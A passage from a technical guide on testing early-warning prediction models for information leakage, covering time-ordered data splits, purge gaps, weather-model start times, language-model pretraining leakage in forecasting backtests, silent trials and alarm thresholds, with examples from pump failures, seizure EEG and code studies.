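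Later corrections are the hardest to undo. A corrected value is usually more accurate than the original, but it doesn't belong in the test because the crew didn't have it in time. If the database has overwritten the original, the tester has to find the raw feed or leave the input out. The presence of a correction can also reveal the outcome, since crews are more likely to check the sensors on a pump that has just failed.

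Summary figures cause the same problem outside engineering. *Time-Consistent Prediction in Higher Education* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts at the end of the second semester which students will drop out. If one of its inputs is a student's grade average over their entire time at university, the prediction uses grades from semesters that haven't happened yet.

### Strict and leaky versions of the same course data

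*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) measured how much such leaks can add. It used public records from the Open University, a British distance-learning university, covering 32,593 enrolments in 22 course runs. The task was to predict, at the end of each of the first eight weeks, whether a student would pass. The inputs were mainly clicks on course pages and, where available, submitted assignments and their scores.

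The LEAP protocol requires the tester to cut every table at the prediction time *before* joining tables or computing totals. Anything learned from the data, such as a scaling factor, must come from the training set alone. For each group of inputs, the program also records the latest time stamp of any record it used, and it stops if that stamp is later than the prediction time.

Under these rules, the best of ten standard models had an AUROC of 0.715 after one week and 0.860 after eight. Lê and colleagues then deliberately broke the rules by including information from after the cut-off, which raised the week-one AUROC of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) from 0.715 to 0.967. Leaking only the assignment data raised it to 0.962, which is unsurprising because the final result depends largely on those assignments. With leaked data, the model looked far better at one week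 than the best model without leaked data did at eight.

Even the strict version may be somewhat too favorable. The data show when students submitted their work but not when they received their scores, so Lê and colleagues assumed that each score was available on submission. This matters most at the later cut-offs, because by week eight the average score was the most important input to the best model, and an essay may take weeks to mark. The researchers also split the students at random, not by date.

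LEAP also has no rule for students who have already withdrawn by the cut-off, though it counts withdrawal as a failure to pass. A student who leaves in week three stops clicking, so a model that flags the student in week eight is detecting a withdrawal that has already happened. Such cases could account for some of the improvement over the eight weeks. *Time-Consistent Prediction in Higher Education* avoids this problem by requiring every test population to contain only people still enrolled at the cut-off.

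### Starting conditions in weather forecasts

Weather forecasting has a leak that researchers have known about for years but still handle in different ways. A forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, called an analysis. Many AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining old observations with a physical model.

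*WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for data-driven weather models, explains that ERA5 processes observations in 12-hour blocks, from 21:00 to 09:00 and from 09:00 to 21:00 Universal Time. Its estimate for midnight can therefore use observations made up to nine hours later. ECMWF's analysis for its live forecasts uses observations made no more than three hours after the forecast's start time. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) estimates that starting from ERA5 adds about six hours of forecast skill, and supports this by running ECMWF's physical model from analyses with the longer and the shorter observation windows.

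*GraphCast* (2022), an early AI weather model, was tested only on forecasts starting at 06:00 and 18:00, when ERA5 also uses observations from only up to three hours ahead. WeatherBench 2 kept the 00:00 and 12:00 starts, mainly because important comparison forecasts existed only for those times. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) argues that using all four start times is acceptable for most purposes, citing the GraphCast team's finding that the effect of start time is small, especially at long lead times.

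Recent work supports this defense for long lead times but not for short ones. In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) tested a small AI model started from ERA5 at midnight and noon. Its average error over lead times of one to ten days was 8.3% lower than that of ECMWF's main physics-based system, which starts from the live analysis. When Cheon started the AI model from the live analysis too, its error rose by 8.8–13.9% on day one but by less than 1.5% after day ten. A comparison based on ERA5 starts is therefore unreliable for one-day warnings, but the choice of start makes little difference for ten-day outlooks.

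Look-ahead probably explains only part of that rise. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes that live analyses come from different software and observation processing than ERA5, so a model trained on ERA5 meets unfamiliar inputs, and small differences can grow during the forecast. The dataset used as the truth also matters. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) started two AI models from both ERA5 and live analyses and found that neither start was consistently better when the live analysis served as the truth.

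Some evaluations leave the mismatch in place. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) starts six AI models from ERA5 and the physics-based model from its own live analysis. It discloses that this difference remains part of the comparison, but readers still can't tell how much of any performance gap comes from the starting data.

Google's Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) come closest to following the rule about availability in *WeatherNext 3*. Their model starts from live data. In one test of rainfall forecasts, they also count the lead time from when the forecast would be ready for use, which they put at seven hours after its nominal start. For a decision at 16:00 about rain at 18:00, the newest available forecast has a nominal start of 09:00. Its nominal lead time is nine hours, but it gives two hours' notice. Live analyses include observations from up to three hours after the nominal start, which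 is harmless because those observations have arrived by the time the forecast comes out.

For most of their other results, Rasp and colleagues count lead time from the nominal start, so a user has to subtract about seven hours. They also compared the operational versions of several models from 1 July to 11 August 2026. Training had ended on 30 June, so no model could have learned from the weather in the test period, but they acknowledge that six weeks is a short test.

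### Answers learned in pretraining

A language model can contain information from after the prediction time. Suppose a tester asks a model trained on text up to the end of 2025 to forecast, as of January 2025, whether a country will enter a recession that year. Even if the tester gives it only documents from before January 2025, the model may have learned the outcome in training. Filtering the documents by date doesn't remove this information, because it is in the model's parameters.

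The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cut-off. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions than on the later ones, which the usual check would treat as a sign of leakage. The likely reason is that a model's knowledge is more relevant to the months just after its cut-off than to later ones.

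Their proof shows that more questions would not solve the problem. The measured error is the error the model would make without remembering any answers, minus the reduction due to memory. A test on past questions measures only this difference, so a low error could come from great skill, up-to-date knowledge or remembered answers.

Even partial memory of the outcome can greatly reduce a model's measured error. Let p be the probability the model would give without that memory and y the outcome (1 or 0), and suppose that memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from p to y. The squared error then falls from (p − y)² to (1 − w)²(p − y)². If the event happened and p was 0.4, the squared error without memory is 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.7 and the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. For a given w, the reduction is largest where the forecast without memory would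 have been badly wrong, so leakage does the most to hide a model's worst mistakes.

To measure leakage, a tester needs information from outside the test. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden drop in performance exactly at the training cut-off, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another option is to compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers.

They tested these methods by planting leaks in the training data of one of two copies of a model. Both copies trained on the same 95 million tokens of text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but the outcomes were removed from the second copy's documents. On questions whose documents had been left out, the copies did about equally well. With one document per question, the squared error of the copy that had read the outcomes was lower by about 0.01, and with 64 documents it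 was lower by 0.063. The cut-off method found the leak at the right date but estimated its size at 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the copy that had read them lean towards "no" and do worse on later questions.

The methods clearly detected leakage in one released model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It lost 0.078 at its December 2025 cut-off, relative to forecasts that related models had made in real time. Compared with two models from other companies, the drop was 0.034, which was not significant. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in the other models they tested on forecasting questions, but many of these comparisons could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11, so some could have missed a leak as large as the one from 64 planted documents.

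A search tool can also give the model information from after the forecast date. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split models' written explanations into single claims, checked when each claim first became public, and weighted it by its effect on the forecast. On 827 questions that the models could not have memorized, claims that became public after the forecast date carried at most 0.6% of the weight when the models had no search tool. With a search tool that was supposed to return only earlier pages, they carried 16.7% to 18.5% across the three models.

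The filter relied on publication dates, which are sometimes wrong and don't reflect later edits. A page published in March and edited in June still carries its March date, so the tester needs the March version. When Zhang and colleagues had the system check each claim's date and discard those dated after the prediction time, the share fell to between 3% and 4%. However, the method checks only what a model writes down, so it misses remembered information that affects the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

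### Changing the future and rerunning

A simple test can detect leaks, except those from pretraining, without anyone having to read the code. The tester computes the score at hour 94, then replaces every record that became available after that hour, including labels, repair tickets and corrections as well as sensor readings. The replacements can come from another pump. The tester then reruns the whole pipeline from the raw tables with the same trained model. If the score at hour 94 changes at all, the pipeline used information from the future to compute it.

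In the pump example, this test catches the centered average, the filled gap, the scaled readings and the badly ordered join. Comparing the output of each preparation step in the two runs shows where the leak begins. The test works best when repeated at many prediction times, because a gap-filling leak shows up only where there is a gap.

The model itself can also use information from after the prediction time. A language model that generates text from left to right should compute its result at each position from only that position and earlier ones. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, test this by running a model on two texts that differ only in the last token and comparing the results at all earlier positions, layer by layer. In a correct model, the difference is exactly zero.

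Engineers usually check the attention masks instead, which stop a position from reading later ones. Kim and colleagues planted 192 faults in eight public models. Checking the masks found none of them, because the faults were elsewhere in the computation. Comparing the two runs found every fault and identified the layer where it began.

The same comparison showed a fault in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. They process long texts in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens respectively, and an indexing error in the step that links the chunks lets later text affect earlier results. A two-line correction reduced the leak in Nemotron-H to exactly zero. The faulty code runs when certain optional software for faster processing is not installed, which is common in research but not necessarily on commercial servers. A monitor that reads such a model's internal results may appear to give early warning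 of something when it is picking up information from later in the text.

Kim and colleagues nearly missed this fault because their first tests used texts of only 48 tokens, shorter than a single chunk. For the pump, the tester should use records longer than both the look-back window and any block in which the software processes data.

They also found that a pass can be uninformative. Three versions of another model, Falcon-H1, showed no difference between the two texts, even after Kim and colleagues had planted faults in them, because in that setup the models gave the same output whatever the input. The tester should therefore check that the score at hour 94 does change when readings from before hour 94 change, and that the test fails after they deliberately add a centered average.

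Even a well-run test misses some leaks. If the file lists the late reading as arriving at hour 93 when it arrived at hour 96, the tester will leave it unchanged and the score won't change. If a correction has overwritten the original reading, both runs will use the corrected value. The test also can't detect leaks from a language model's training data, because changing the input doesn't change what the model learned in training.

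## Splitting the data in time order

Most machine-learning software divides data into a training set and a test set by shuffling the rows. With a pump's hourly records, this puts neighboring hours, which share nearly all their readings, in both sets. The model can then score well on a test hour by recognizing readings it saw in training.

Suppose the shuffle puts 80% of the hours into the training set. For any test hour, there is a 96% chance that at least one adjacent hour is in the training set. The failure at hour 100 has four positive hours, 91 to 94. When one of them is in the test set, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set.

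A program can exploit this without reading any sensor data. For each test hour, it finds the nearest training hour and copies its label, choosing at random when two are equally near. With the too-late hours left out, it flags 87% of the positive hours on average. Real models don't usually get the hour as an input, but the temperature, the load and the slow drift of a sensor can identify the hour almost as well. If every test hour comes after every training hour, the same program copies the last training label each time. That label is almost always 0, in which case the program never gives a warning.

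### Seizure recordings split three ways

Shultz, Meyer and Irazoqui (2023), in *Randomized Data Splitting Leads to Inflated Performance for Seizure Forecasting Algorithms*, measured the effect on a public set of EEG recordings from a Boston children's hospital. For each patient, they trained networks to classify five-second segments as either from the hour before a seizure or from a baseline period hours away from one. They used equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%.

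| Network | Accuracy, shuffled pieces | Points lost when each stretch is cut in time order | Points lost when the whole sequence is cut in time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 11.7 | 27.0 |
| Convolutional network with memory (CNN-LSTM) | 88.5% | 12.4 | 32.5 |
| TiSc Net | 90.2% | 7.3 | 15.9 |

In the middle version, the network can train on the early minutes of a pre-seizure hour and be tested on the later minutes of the same hour. Neighboring pieces no longer alternate between the training and test sets, and the first two networks score about 12 points lower as a result. They lose another 15 to 20 points when the split is made across the whole sequence, which leaves the CNN-LSTM at about 56%, barely better than guessing. TiSc Net held up best, but Meyer is one of its designers, and the results come from a short conference abstract about a single dataset.

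In many seizure studies, readers can't tell how large this effect was. In *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows*, Alasade, Gehani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 studies from 2016 to 2025 and rated eight at high risk of bias, nine as unclear and none at low risk. Common reasons were overlapping windows and too little independence between training and test data. Some of the nine unclear studies may have split their data properly without the papers reporting it.

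### Testing with events that never happened

In *Machine learning seizure prediction*, West and colleagues (2023) marked fake seizures, unconnected to the patients' biology, in real EEG recordings and trained a neural network to identify them. As is common in the field, they labelled whole stretches of recording and then picked validation windows from them at random. The network could learn to identify the fake seizures because windows from the same stretch resemble each other whatever the label means.

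A tester can turn this into a placebo test for any early-warning system. For the pumps, the tester draws random fake failure times from healthy records, matching the real failures in number and minimum gap, then labels, splits, trains and scores exactly as before. No system can predict a randomly drawn time from the readings, so the AUROC should average 0.5 and the precision should match the base rate. The label-copying program above would score as well on the fake failures as on the real ones, which would show that its score doesn't come from predicting failures.

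One placebo run is not enough, because with few events the score can land well above or below 0.5 by chance. A hundred runs, each with newly drawn fake failures, show how widely the score varies. If the model scores 0.90 on the real failures and averages 0.85 on the fake ones, it has learned little about failures. If its scores on the fake ones average 0.5 but range from 0.3 to 0.7, a score of 0.68 on the real ones isn't convincing either.

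The placebo test catches faults in the split and in other steps that treat real and fake failures alike, but not leaks that only a real failure produces, such as a repair ticket among the inputs or an onset that the crew logged late.

### Later data or new units

There are several better ways to divide the data, and the right one depends on where the system will run. Suppose a company has a year of records from 50 pumps.

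| Split | Training data | Test data | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chronological split | All 50 pumps, January to August | The same pumps, September to December | How well will the model do on these pumps from now on? |
| Repeated forward splits | All 50 pumps up to June, then up to August, then up to October | The two months after each cut-off | The same, and how much does the result vary between periods? |
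| By unit | 40 pumps, the whole year | The other 10 pumps, the whole year | How well will it do on a pump it has never seen, if conditions stay the same? |
| By unit and time | 40 pumps, January to August | The other 10 pumps, September to December | How well will it do on a new pump from now on? |

A unit is whatever produces records that resemble each other, such as a patient, a machine or, for a language model, a prompt.

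Testing a model on later data from the units it was trained on can make it look much better than it would be on new units. Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection*, re-examined a leak detector reported to be 100% accurate. The data came from a six-meter laboratory pipe that carried air and water at 15 combinations of flow speed, with no leak, one leak or two. The original test split the data chronologically, using the first 80% for training and the last 20% for testing. Suleiman and colleagues repeated it and got an accuracy of 93.3%. But each recording lasted only 30 seconds, so the test data were recorded just seconds after the training data, under the same flow conditions.

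They then held out one flow condition at a time and left the flow speeds out of the inputs. Accuracy fell by 34.2 points to 59.1%, where guessing would give 33%, and the model raised a false alarm on 34.1% of the windows without a leak. Most of the fall came from the split, and leaving out the flow speeds accounted for only 3.5 points. This is a detection task, but a pump model would face the same difficulty at a load missing from its training data.

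The fall can be just as large when the data are split by patient. Shafiezadeh, Duma and colleagues (2023), in *Methodological Issues in Evaluating Machine Learning Models for EEG Seizure Prediction*, compared leaving one patient out with random cross-validation, which divides the data randomly into several parts, or folds, and uses each in turn as the test set. When tested on patients left out of training, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 79% to 50% on the Boston recordings and from 82% to 51% on recordings from the researchers' own clinic, so what it had learned did not carry over to new patients.

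Seizure prediction may still work for new patients if the device first learns from each patient's own data. Shafiezadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Deep Learning Classifiers for Patient-Independent Electroencephalogram Seizure Forecasting*, tried this with a neural network on the Boston recordings. Its accuracy was 82% with random splitting and 54% on unseen patients. Extra training on one seizure from the new patient raised the latter figure to 66%, and training on two raised it to 69%.

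The gain is probably real, but the researchers chose the second calibration seizure at random, so the network may have trained on a later seizure and been tested on an earlier one. A stricter evaluation would calibrate the network on each new patient's first one or two seizures and test it on the rest.

Splitting by both unit and time most closely matches selling a system to a new customer, but it leaves the most data unused. If four fifths of the pumps and the first 70% of the period go into training, the training set holds 56% of the records and the test set 6%. The unused 38% come from training pumps in the test period or test pumps in the training period. Splitting by unit alone uses all the records, but events that hit many pumps at once, such as a heat wave or a bad batch of bearings, can then appear in both sets.

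### How long the gap must be

A chronological split can still leak information across the boundary between training and test data, because the labels and inputs both cover more than one hour. To prevent this, the tester discards a stretch of data between the two periods, called a *purge gap*.

The label of a training prediction at hour t is complete only at hour t + h + W − 1, or t + 9 for the pump, so the earliest honest test prediction t′ comes one hour later:

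t′ ≥ t + h + W = t + 10.

That gap makes sure the label was known, but the two predictions can still share raw data. The test prediction reads the latest L = 24 hours, which begin at t′ − 23. To share nothing with the training label, it must begin after hour t + 9, so t′ − 23 ≥ t + 10. This gives

t′ ≥ t + L + h + W − 1 = t + 33.

If the last training prediction is at hour 1000, its label uses data up to hour 1009. A test prediction at hour 1033 uses data from hours 1010 to 1033, which doesn't overlap with the data used for that label. The tester throws away the 32 prediction times in between.

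The 10-hour gap is needed to keep the test realistic, since no real system could have trained on those labels sooner. The 33-hour gap is more of a precaution. A live model also reads hours from its training data on its first day in service, so a test that allows this is still realistic. The first day hardly matters in a test period of several months, but it matters a lot when the tester cuts the record into many short test periods, each with its own boundary. If a test period has training data both before and after it, it needs a gap of the same length at both ends.

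Even a 33-hour gap may be too short. If a bearing takes three weeks to wear out, a cut in the middle of those weeks puts parts of the same decline in both the training and test data, and the tester should move the cut or drop that failure. The tester can check for remaining overlap by lengthening the gap step by step. If the score keeps falling as the gap grows well beyond 33 hours, the training and test data still share information, though some of the fall may come from the model growing out of date.

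Gurjar and Camp, for example, trained their forecasts of surges in network alerts on data up to 15 January 2025 and tested them on data from 16 January to 2 February. Their label looks 30 minutes ahead, so they removed 30 minutes of data on each side of the boundary. The first half hour keeps the training labels from depending on test data. The second easily covers the test inputs, which look back only about ten minutes, apart from a smoothed average that fades quickly.

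### Making the windows before or after the split

If the tester turns the whole record into input windows before splitting it, some training windows will reach into the test period. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) compared building the windows before the split with building them separately on each side of it. They used 1,462 daily temperatures and an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences.

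With ten-fold cross-validation on consecutive blocks, building the windows before splitting the data made the error look up to 20.5% lower. The largest effect was for forecasts three days ahead. For forecasts one day ahead with the same ten-day window, it was 3.7%. With a single chronological split, the effect stayed below 5% in every setting, and in one setting the leaky version did slightly worse. A likely reason is that most blocks in ten-fold cross-validation have training data on both sides, so a short test block has two edges where data can leak, while a single long test period has one.

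These figures come from one small dataset, and some of the clean results were unstable. For forecasts two days ahead, the clean error from ten-fold cross-validation varied about forty times as much between runs as the leaky one. The leak's effect may therefore have been smaller than the headline figure, but building windows after the split takes no extra work.

### Splitting code by file, by commit and by date

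A purge gap deals with shared readings, but records can also share an outcome, and then a random split misleads even if the inputs are clean. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, gives a frank account of this mistake. The study followed 32.5 million lines of code in 120 software projects and tried to predict, from what was known when a programmer added a line, how soon someone would remove it.

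An early version of the model reached an AUROC of 0.92, which Gurov did not believe. The training and test sets contained different files, and no input came from after the time of prediction. But programmers save their changes in batches called commits, and one commit can add lines to many files, so lines from the same commit could be in both sets. Those lines have a similar context and often disappear together.

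Gurov then changed the split but kept the same model and lines. The measure was concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model puts in the right order of survival. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5.

| Split | Concordance for removal |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| Keeping lines removed in the same event together | 0.77 |
| By commit or by directory | about 0.75 |
| Forward in time | 0.72 |

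A split by repository, which tests the model on whole projects left out of training, gave the lowest figures, though Gurov points out that it measures something different.

The 0.72 is also the highest result for removal. Gurov repeated the forward test at five cut-off dates, and concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects happened to be clearing out old code. A single chronological split could have given any result in that range. For small local edits, concordance stayed between 0.70 and 0.76, so the model's ability to predict those is better established.

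The table suggests a check that works in any field. The tester splits the data by larger and larger units and compares the scores. For pumps, the units might be hours, then days, then whole failures, then whole pumps. A steep drop in the score at one step shows what the model was relying on. If the score drops when hours from the same failure can no longer be in both the training and test sets, the model had been recognizing individual failures.

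### When few events are left to test on

The most common practical objection to a chronological split is that it leaves too few events. *Deep learning from wristband sensor data* (2019), a study of seizure forecasting, put each patient's last seizure in the test set, the one before it in the validation set and all earlier ones in training. This required at least three seizures per patient, which only 21 patients had.

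If each patient has only one seizure in the test set, each patient's recall is either 0% or 100%, so recall is only informative when pooled across patients. If 14 of 21 seizures had a timely warning, pooled recall would be 67%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 83%. *AI Health Coach Prototype and Personalized Pathophysiological Hypotheses*, a study of one person's chronic pain, shows how much recall can change when there are few events. The test period contained one flare of arm pain, which the model caught, so recall was 100%. A longer follow-up added one more flare, which the model missed, and recall fell to 50%.

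A random split supplies thousands of test windows, but they are not independent, so it doesn't solve this problem. In the 2023 study by Shafiezadeh and colleagues, all five patients with exactly two seizures had a recall between 49.8% and 50.2% under random cross-validation. Most likely, the classifier flagged nearly every window before one seizure and almost none before the other. Each of those patients provided two observations, no matter how many windows the researchers cut.

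Margins of error should therefore come from resampling whole failures or whole pumps, not individual hours. In the code study, confidence intervals became 2.4 to 19 times as wide once Gurov accounted for similarities between lines from the same project.

Repeated forward splits recover some of the lost events, because each period after the first cut-off is used once for testing and then added to the training data. The early models are trained on few failures, so the average result may understate the final model's performance.

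### Drift and retraining

A chronological split can also lower a model's score because the world changes, and the score should reflect this because users will get the later performance. Pumps age and operators change their habits, so a model trained in spring may do worse in autumn even if the shuffled test had no leak. The test should keep the old model or retrain it according to what the users plan to do.

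Lopes and colleagues compared the two plans for seizure prediction and found that models retrained after each new test seizure did better than models trained once and tested on all the remaining seizures. *Online Prediction of Lead Seizures from iEEG Data*, a study of dogs with electrodes implanted in the skull, describes a system designed for weekly retraining. For one dog, the only missed seizure came after a two-month gap in the recordings, when the model had no recent training data. Training on more events also helped. In another dog, false alarms fell from 1.01 to 0.75 a day as the number of pre-seizure recordings in training rose from two to five.

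To estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from drift, a tester can run a third test in which the model trains on data from before and after the test period, with a 33-hour gap on each side. The gaps remove near-copies of the test data from training, but the model can still learn what conditions were like around that time. The drop from the shuffled test to this one is mostly due to near-copies. Any further drop in the forward test is mostly due to drift, although the forward model also has less training data.

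### When ordinary cross-validation is defensible

Random folds are sometimes valid for data in time order. In his contribution to *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, Christoph Bergmeir notes that they are valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict the next value of a series from its own past values. *lassopack* (2019), which describes a statistics package, adds the main condition, that the model's errors must be uncorrelated.

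Testing on shuffled rows works when each row already contains the past values that matter, because the remaining error is then a new random shock that neighboring rows in the training set don't help predict. If the model leaves out something that persists, such as the weather or the operator on duty, its errors at neighboring hours will be similar, and it will score better on a shuffled test by memorizing them.

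Early warnings at a fixed lead usually break this condition even when the model is perfect. For example, neighboring hourly values of the pump's vibration have a correlation of 0.9. A forecast made at hour 90 for hour 96 misses the random shocks of hours 91 to 96, and the forecast made one hour later misses those of hours 92 to 97. The two errors share five shocks and have a correlation of 0.82. Warning labels overlap in the same way, since the windows for hours 90 and 91 share three of their four hours. The proof of validity covers forecasts one step ahead, not warnings six hours ahead.

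*lassopack* describes one compromise, "h-block" cross-validation, which leaves out a block of observations between the training and validation data, much like a purge gap. It also describes rolling validation several steps ahead, with a training period that either grows or keeps a fixed length. Cross-validation by whole pump is reasonable if the company wants to know how well the system works on new pumps and conditions are stable. Ordinary folds are also acceptable for quick comparisons of settings inside the training period, provided the final result comes from later data. But shuffled folds can favor the models that memorize best, so the tester may pick the wrong one.

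### Running the model silently

Every split described so far uses data that already existed during development. The developers may have tried twenty versions and kept the one that did best on the "future" test period, in which case that period is no longer unseen. The strictest split fixes the model and its threshold first, then tests them on data collected afterward. A *silent trial* does this by running the system on live data while hiding its scores from anyone who could act on them.

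This prevents several of the earlier mistakes. The model can't use a late sensor reading before it arrives or a correction before someone makes it. Nobody sees the alerts, so nobody can act on them and prevent the failures the model predicts.

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains that the length of a silent trial depends on how often the event occurs and how far ahead the model predicts. If each of 50 pumps fails about once every two years, a trial must run for nearly ten months to include 20 failures. The last label is complete nine hours after the last prediction, so waiting for it adds almost nothing. A model that predicts death within six months would need another half year for its last labels.

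A silent trial is possible even in a busy hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months while staff could not see its predictions.

Systems tend to perform worse in silent trials than in tests on old data. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month silent run on 884 clinical notes in 2025. The system's task was to detect harmful side effects of cancer treatment already recorded in the notes. It did worse than it had on past records, which the researchers attributed to changes in the patients and in how staff wrote notes.

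A prediction task gave a similar result. *From prediction to practice* trained a model on appointments from 2015 to 2021 to predict which patients would miss an MRI scan, then ran it silently for 13 months, from February 2022 to March 2023, on 5,882 new appointments. AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 and AUPRC from 0.29 to 0.24. Part of the drop came from drift in the most useful input, the recorded reason for the appointment. The share of appointments with no reason given was 13% to 15% from 2015 to 2019, but 5% to 6% by the time the hospital began acting on the predictions.

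## Turning scores into alarms and counting them

After a clean split, the tester has a score for every hour of the test period, but a repair crew responds to alarms. The tester therefore needs a rule that turns scores into alarms, and must apply it to the test data exactly as the live system would. The result can depend on that rule, and on what the tester counts, as much as on the model.

### Setting the threshold

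The *false-alarm budget* is the highest rate of false alarms that the people who answer them will accept. Suppose a crew looks after 50 pumps and will accept one wasted call-out a week. Together the pumps run for 8,400 hours a week, so the budget is one false alarm per 8,400 pump-hours. A model that wrongly flags only 1% of healthy hours would send the crew about 84 false alarms a week if every flag reached them.

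The tester runs the model on the validation data, which come after the training data and before the test data, and finds the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within the budget. A higher threshold would miss more failures for no gain. The tester then applies this threshold to the test period. If false alarms there exceed the budget, the tester reports the excess and leaves the threshold unchanged, because nobody can tune a live system on data from its own future. The excess can be large. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm budget on a benchmark for AI agents, and the main monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data.

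Gao also works out how much validation data a threshold needs. Suppose the tester sets it at the highest score found in m event-free records, so that none of them sets off an alarm. The chance that more than 5% of new records would set one off is 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. A 10% budget needs 29 records, and a 1% budget needs 299. The records must be independent, so 59 weeks from one pump don't qualify. By similar arithmetic, the crew's budget requires about 25,000 pump-hours without a false alarm, or three weeks of data from the whole fleet.

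This caution lowers recall. With 100 event-free records and a 5% budget, Gao's rule lets only one record set off an alarm, while the simpler rule that De Negri and colleagues use would allow five. The simpler rule keeps the false-alarm rate close to the budget on average, but Gao's also protects against a validation sample that happens to produce unusually few false alarms. Neither rule helps if conditions change between validation and test, which is how Gao explains the excess false alarms on the agent benchmark.

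Testers can also start from something other than a budget for false alarms. De Negri and colleagues note that where a missed failure is worse than a false alarm, the tester can fix the share of misses instead. Lauritsen and colleagues describe a hospital study that fixed the number of alerts per hour, to limit how many reached front-line staff. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, a 2026 study of sepsis alerts at NewYork-Presbyterian hospital, argues that a threshold based on predicted risk alone is not the best one when staff can answer only a limited number of alerts. Some researchers fix precision, but precision depends on the base rate, so the threshold would have to change whenever failures became rarer.

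### From flagged hours to alarms

If every flagged hour sent the crew a message, one failing pump could send ten. Two kinds of rule reduce this number.

A *persistence rule* raises an alarm only after several flags. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes a system that issues an internal warning whenever the estimated risk passes 0.5, and alerts staff only after a set number of warnings within a set number of hours.

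A *silencing rule* blocks further alarms for a while after each one. The best-known example is in a system that predicts circulatory failure, which Hyland, Faltys and colleagues built from intensive care records in Bern and described in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019). It calculates a new score every five minutes and stays silent for 30 minutes after each alarm. If the patient's circulation fails and recovers during the silence, the system resets so that it can warn of another failure. Yèche, Burger and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) that silencing has to follow wrong alarms as well as right ones, because nobody knows yet whether an alarm is right.

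Suppose the model flags the pump that fails at hour 100 at hours 40, 70 and 71, and at every hour from 90 to 99. With a required lead of six hours and a four-hour warning window, only the alarms at hours 91 to 94 count as correct.

| Rule | Alarms | Right, counting every alarm | Right, counting each failure once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged hour is an alarm | 13 | 4 of 13 | 1 of 5 |
| Alarm after two flagged hours in a row | 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
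| The same, then no new alarm for four hours | 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 |

The last column leaves out repeats that come after a timely alarm for the same failure. Silencing cuts the crew's messages from ten to four and still gives nine hours' notice. But if every alarm counts, precision falls from 40% to 25%, because silencing removes repeated correct alarms along with the wrong ones. Handler, Feied and Gillam (2021) argue more generally, in *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden*, that the first correct alarm for an event is useful and later ones may only annoy, yet ordinary precision gives all of them full credit. They propose weighting each alarm by how useful it is when it arrives.

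Both rules can also reduce lead time. If the flags had started at hour 94, the persistence rule would have delayed the alarm to hour 95, which is too late. Twelve hours of silence after an alarm at hour 88 would block every timely alarm, and the test would record a false alarm and a missed failure. A silence no longer than the warning window can't cause this. For example, an alarm at hour 90 warns of a failure in hours 96 to 99, and the next possible alarm, at hour 94, warns of one in hours 100 to 103, so there is no gap between the two windows.

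The tester should set the threshold with these rules running, because they change how many false alarms each threshold produces. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) describes another weakness of replaying old records. The alarms never reached anyone, whereas in a live system the staff would have acted on the first alarm, and the later ones might never have occurred.

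### Counting by hour, by failure and by record

Whether a tester counts hours or failures can change which of two monitors looks better. Suppose there are 20 pump failures with four positive hours before each, or 80 positive hours in total. One monitor flags all four hours before five of the failures and nothing before the rest. Another flags one positive hour before each of the 20. If the tester counts hours, both monitors have a recall of 25%. If the tester counts failures, the first has a recall of 25% and the second 100%, and the crew would much prefer the second.

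Counting by hour also makes false alarms look rare. If a model has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each healthy hour, and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 hours is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

Neighboring hours resemble each other, so false alarms tend to cluster and the true figure is usually lower. Without knowing how the hours depend on each other, the tester can say only that the figure is between 1% and 100%. Counting false alarms directly over whole records avoids this problem.

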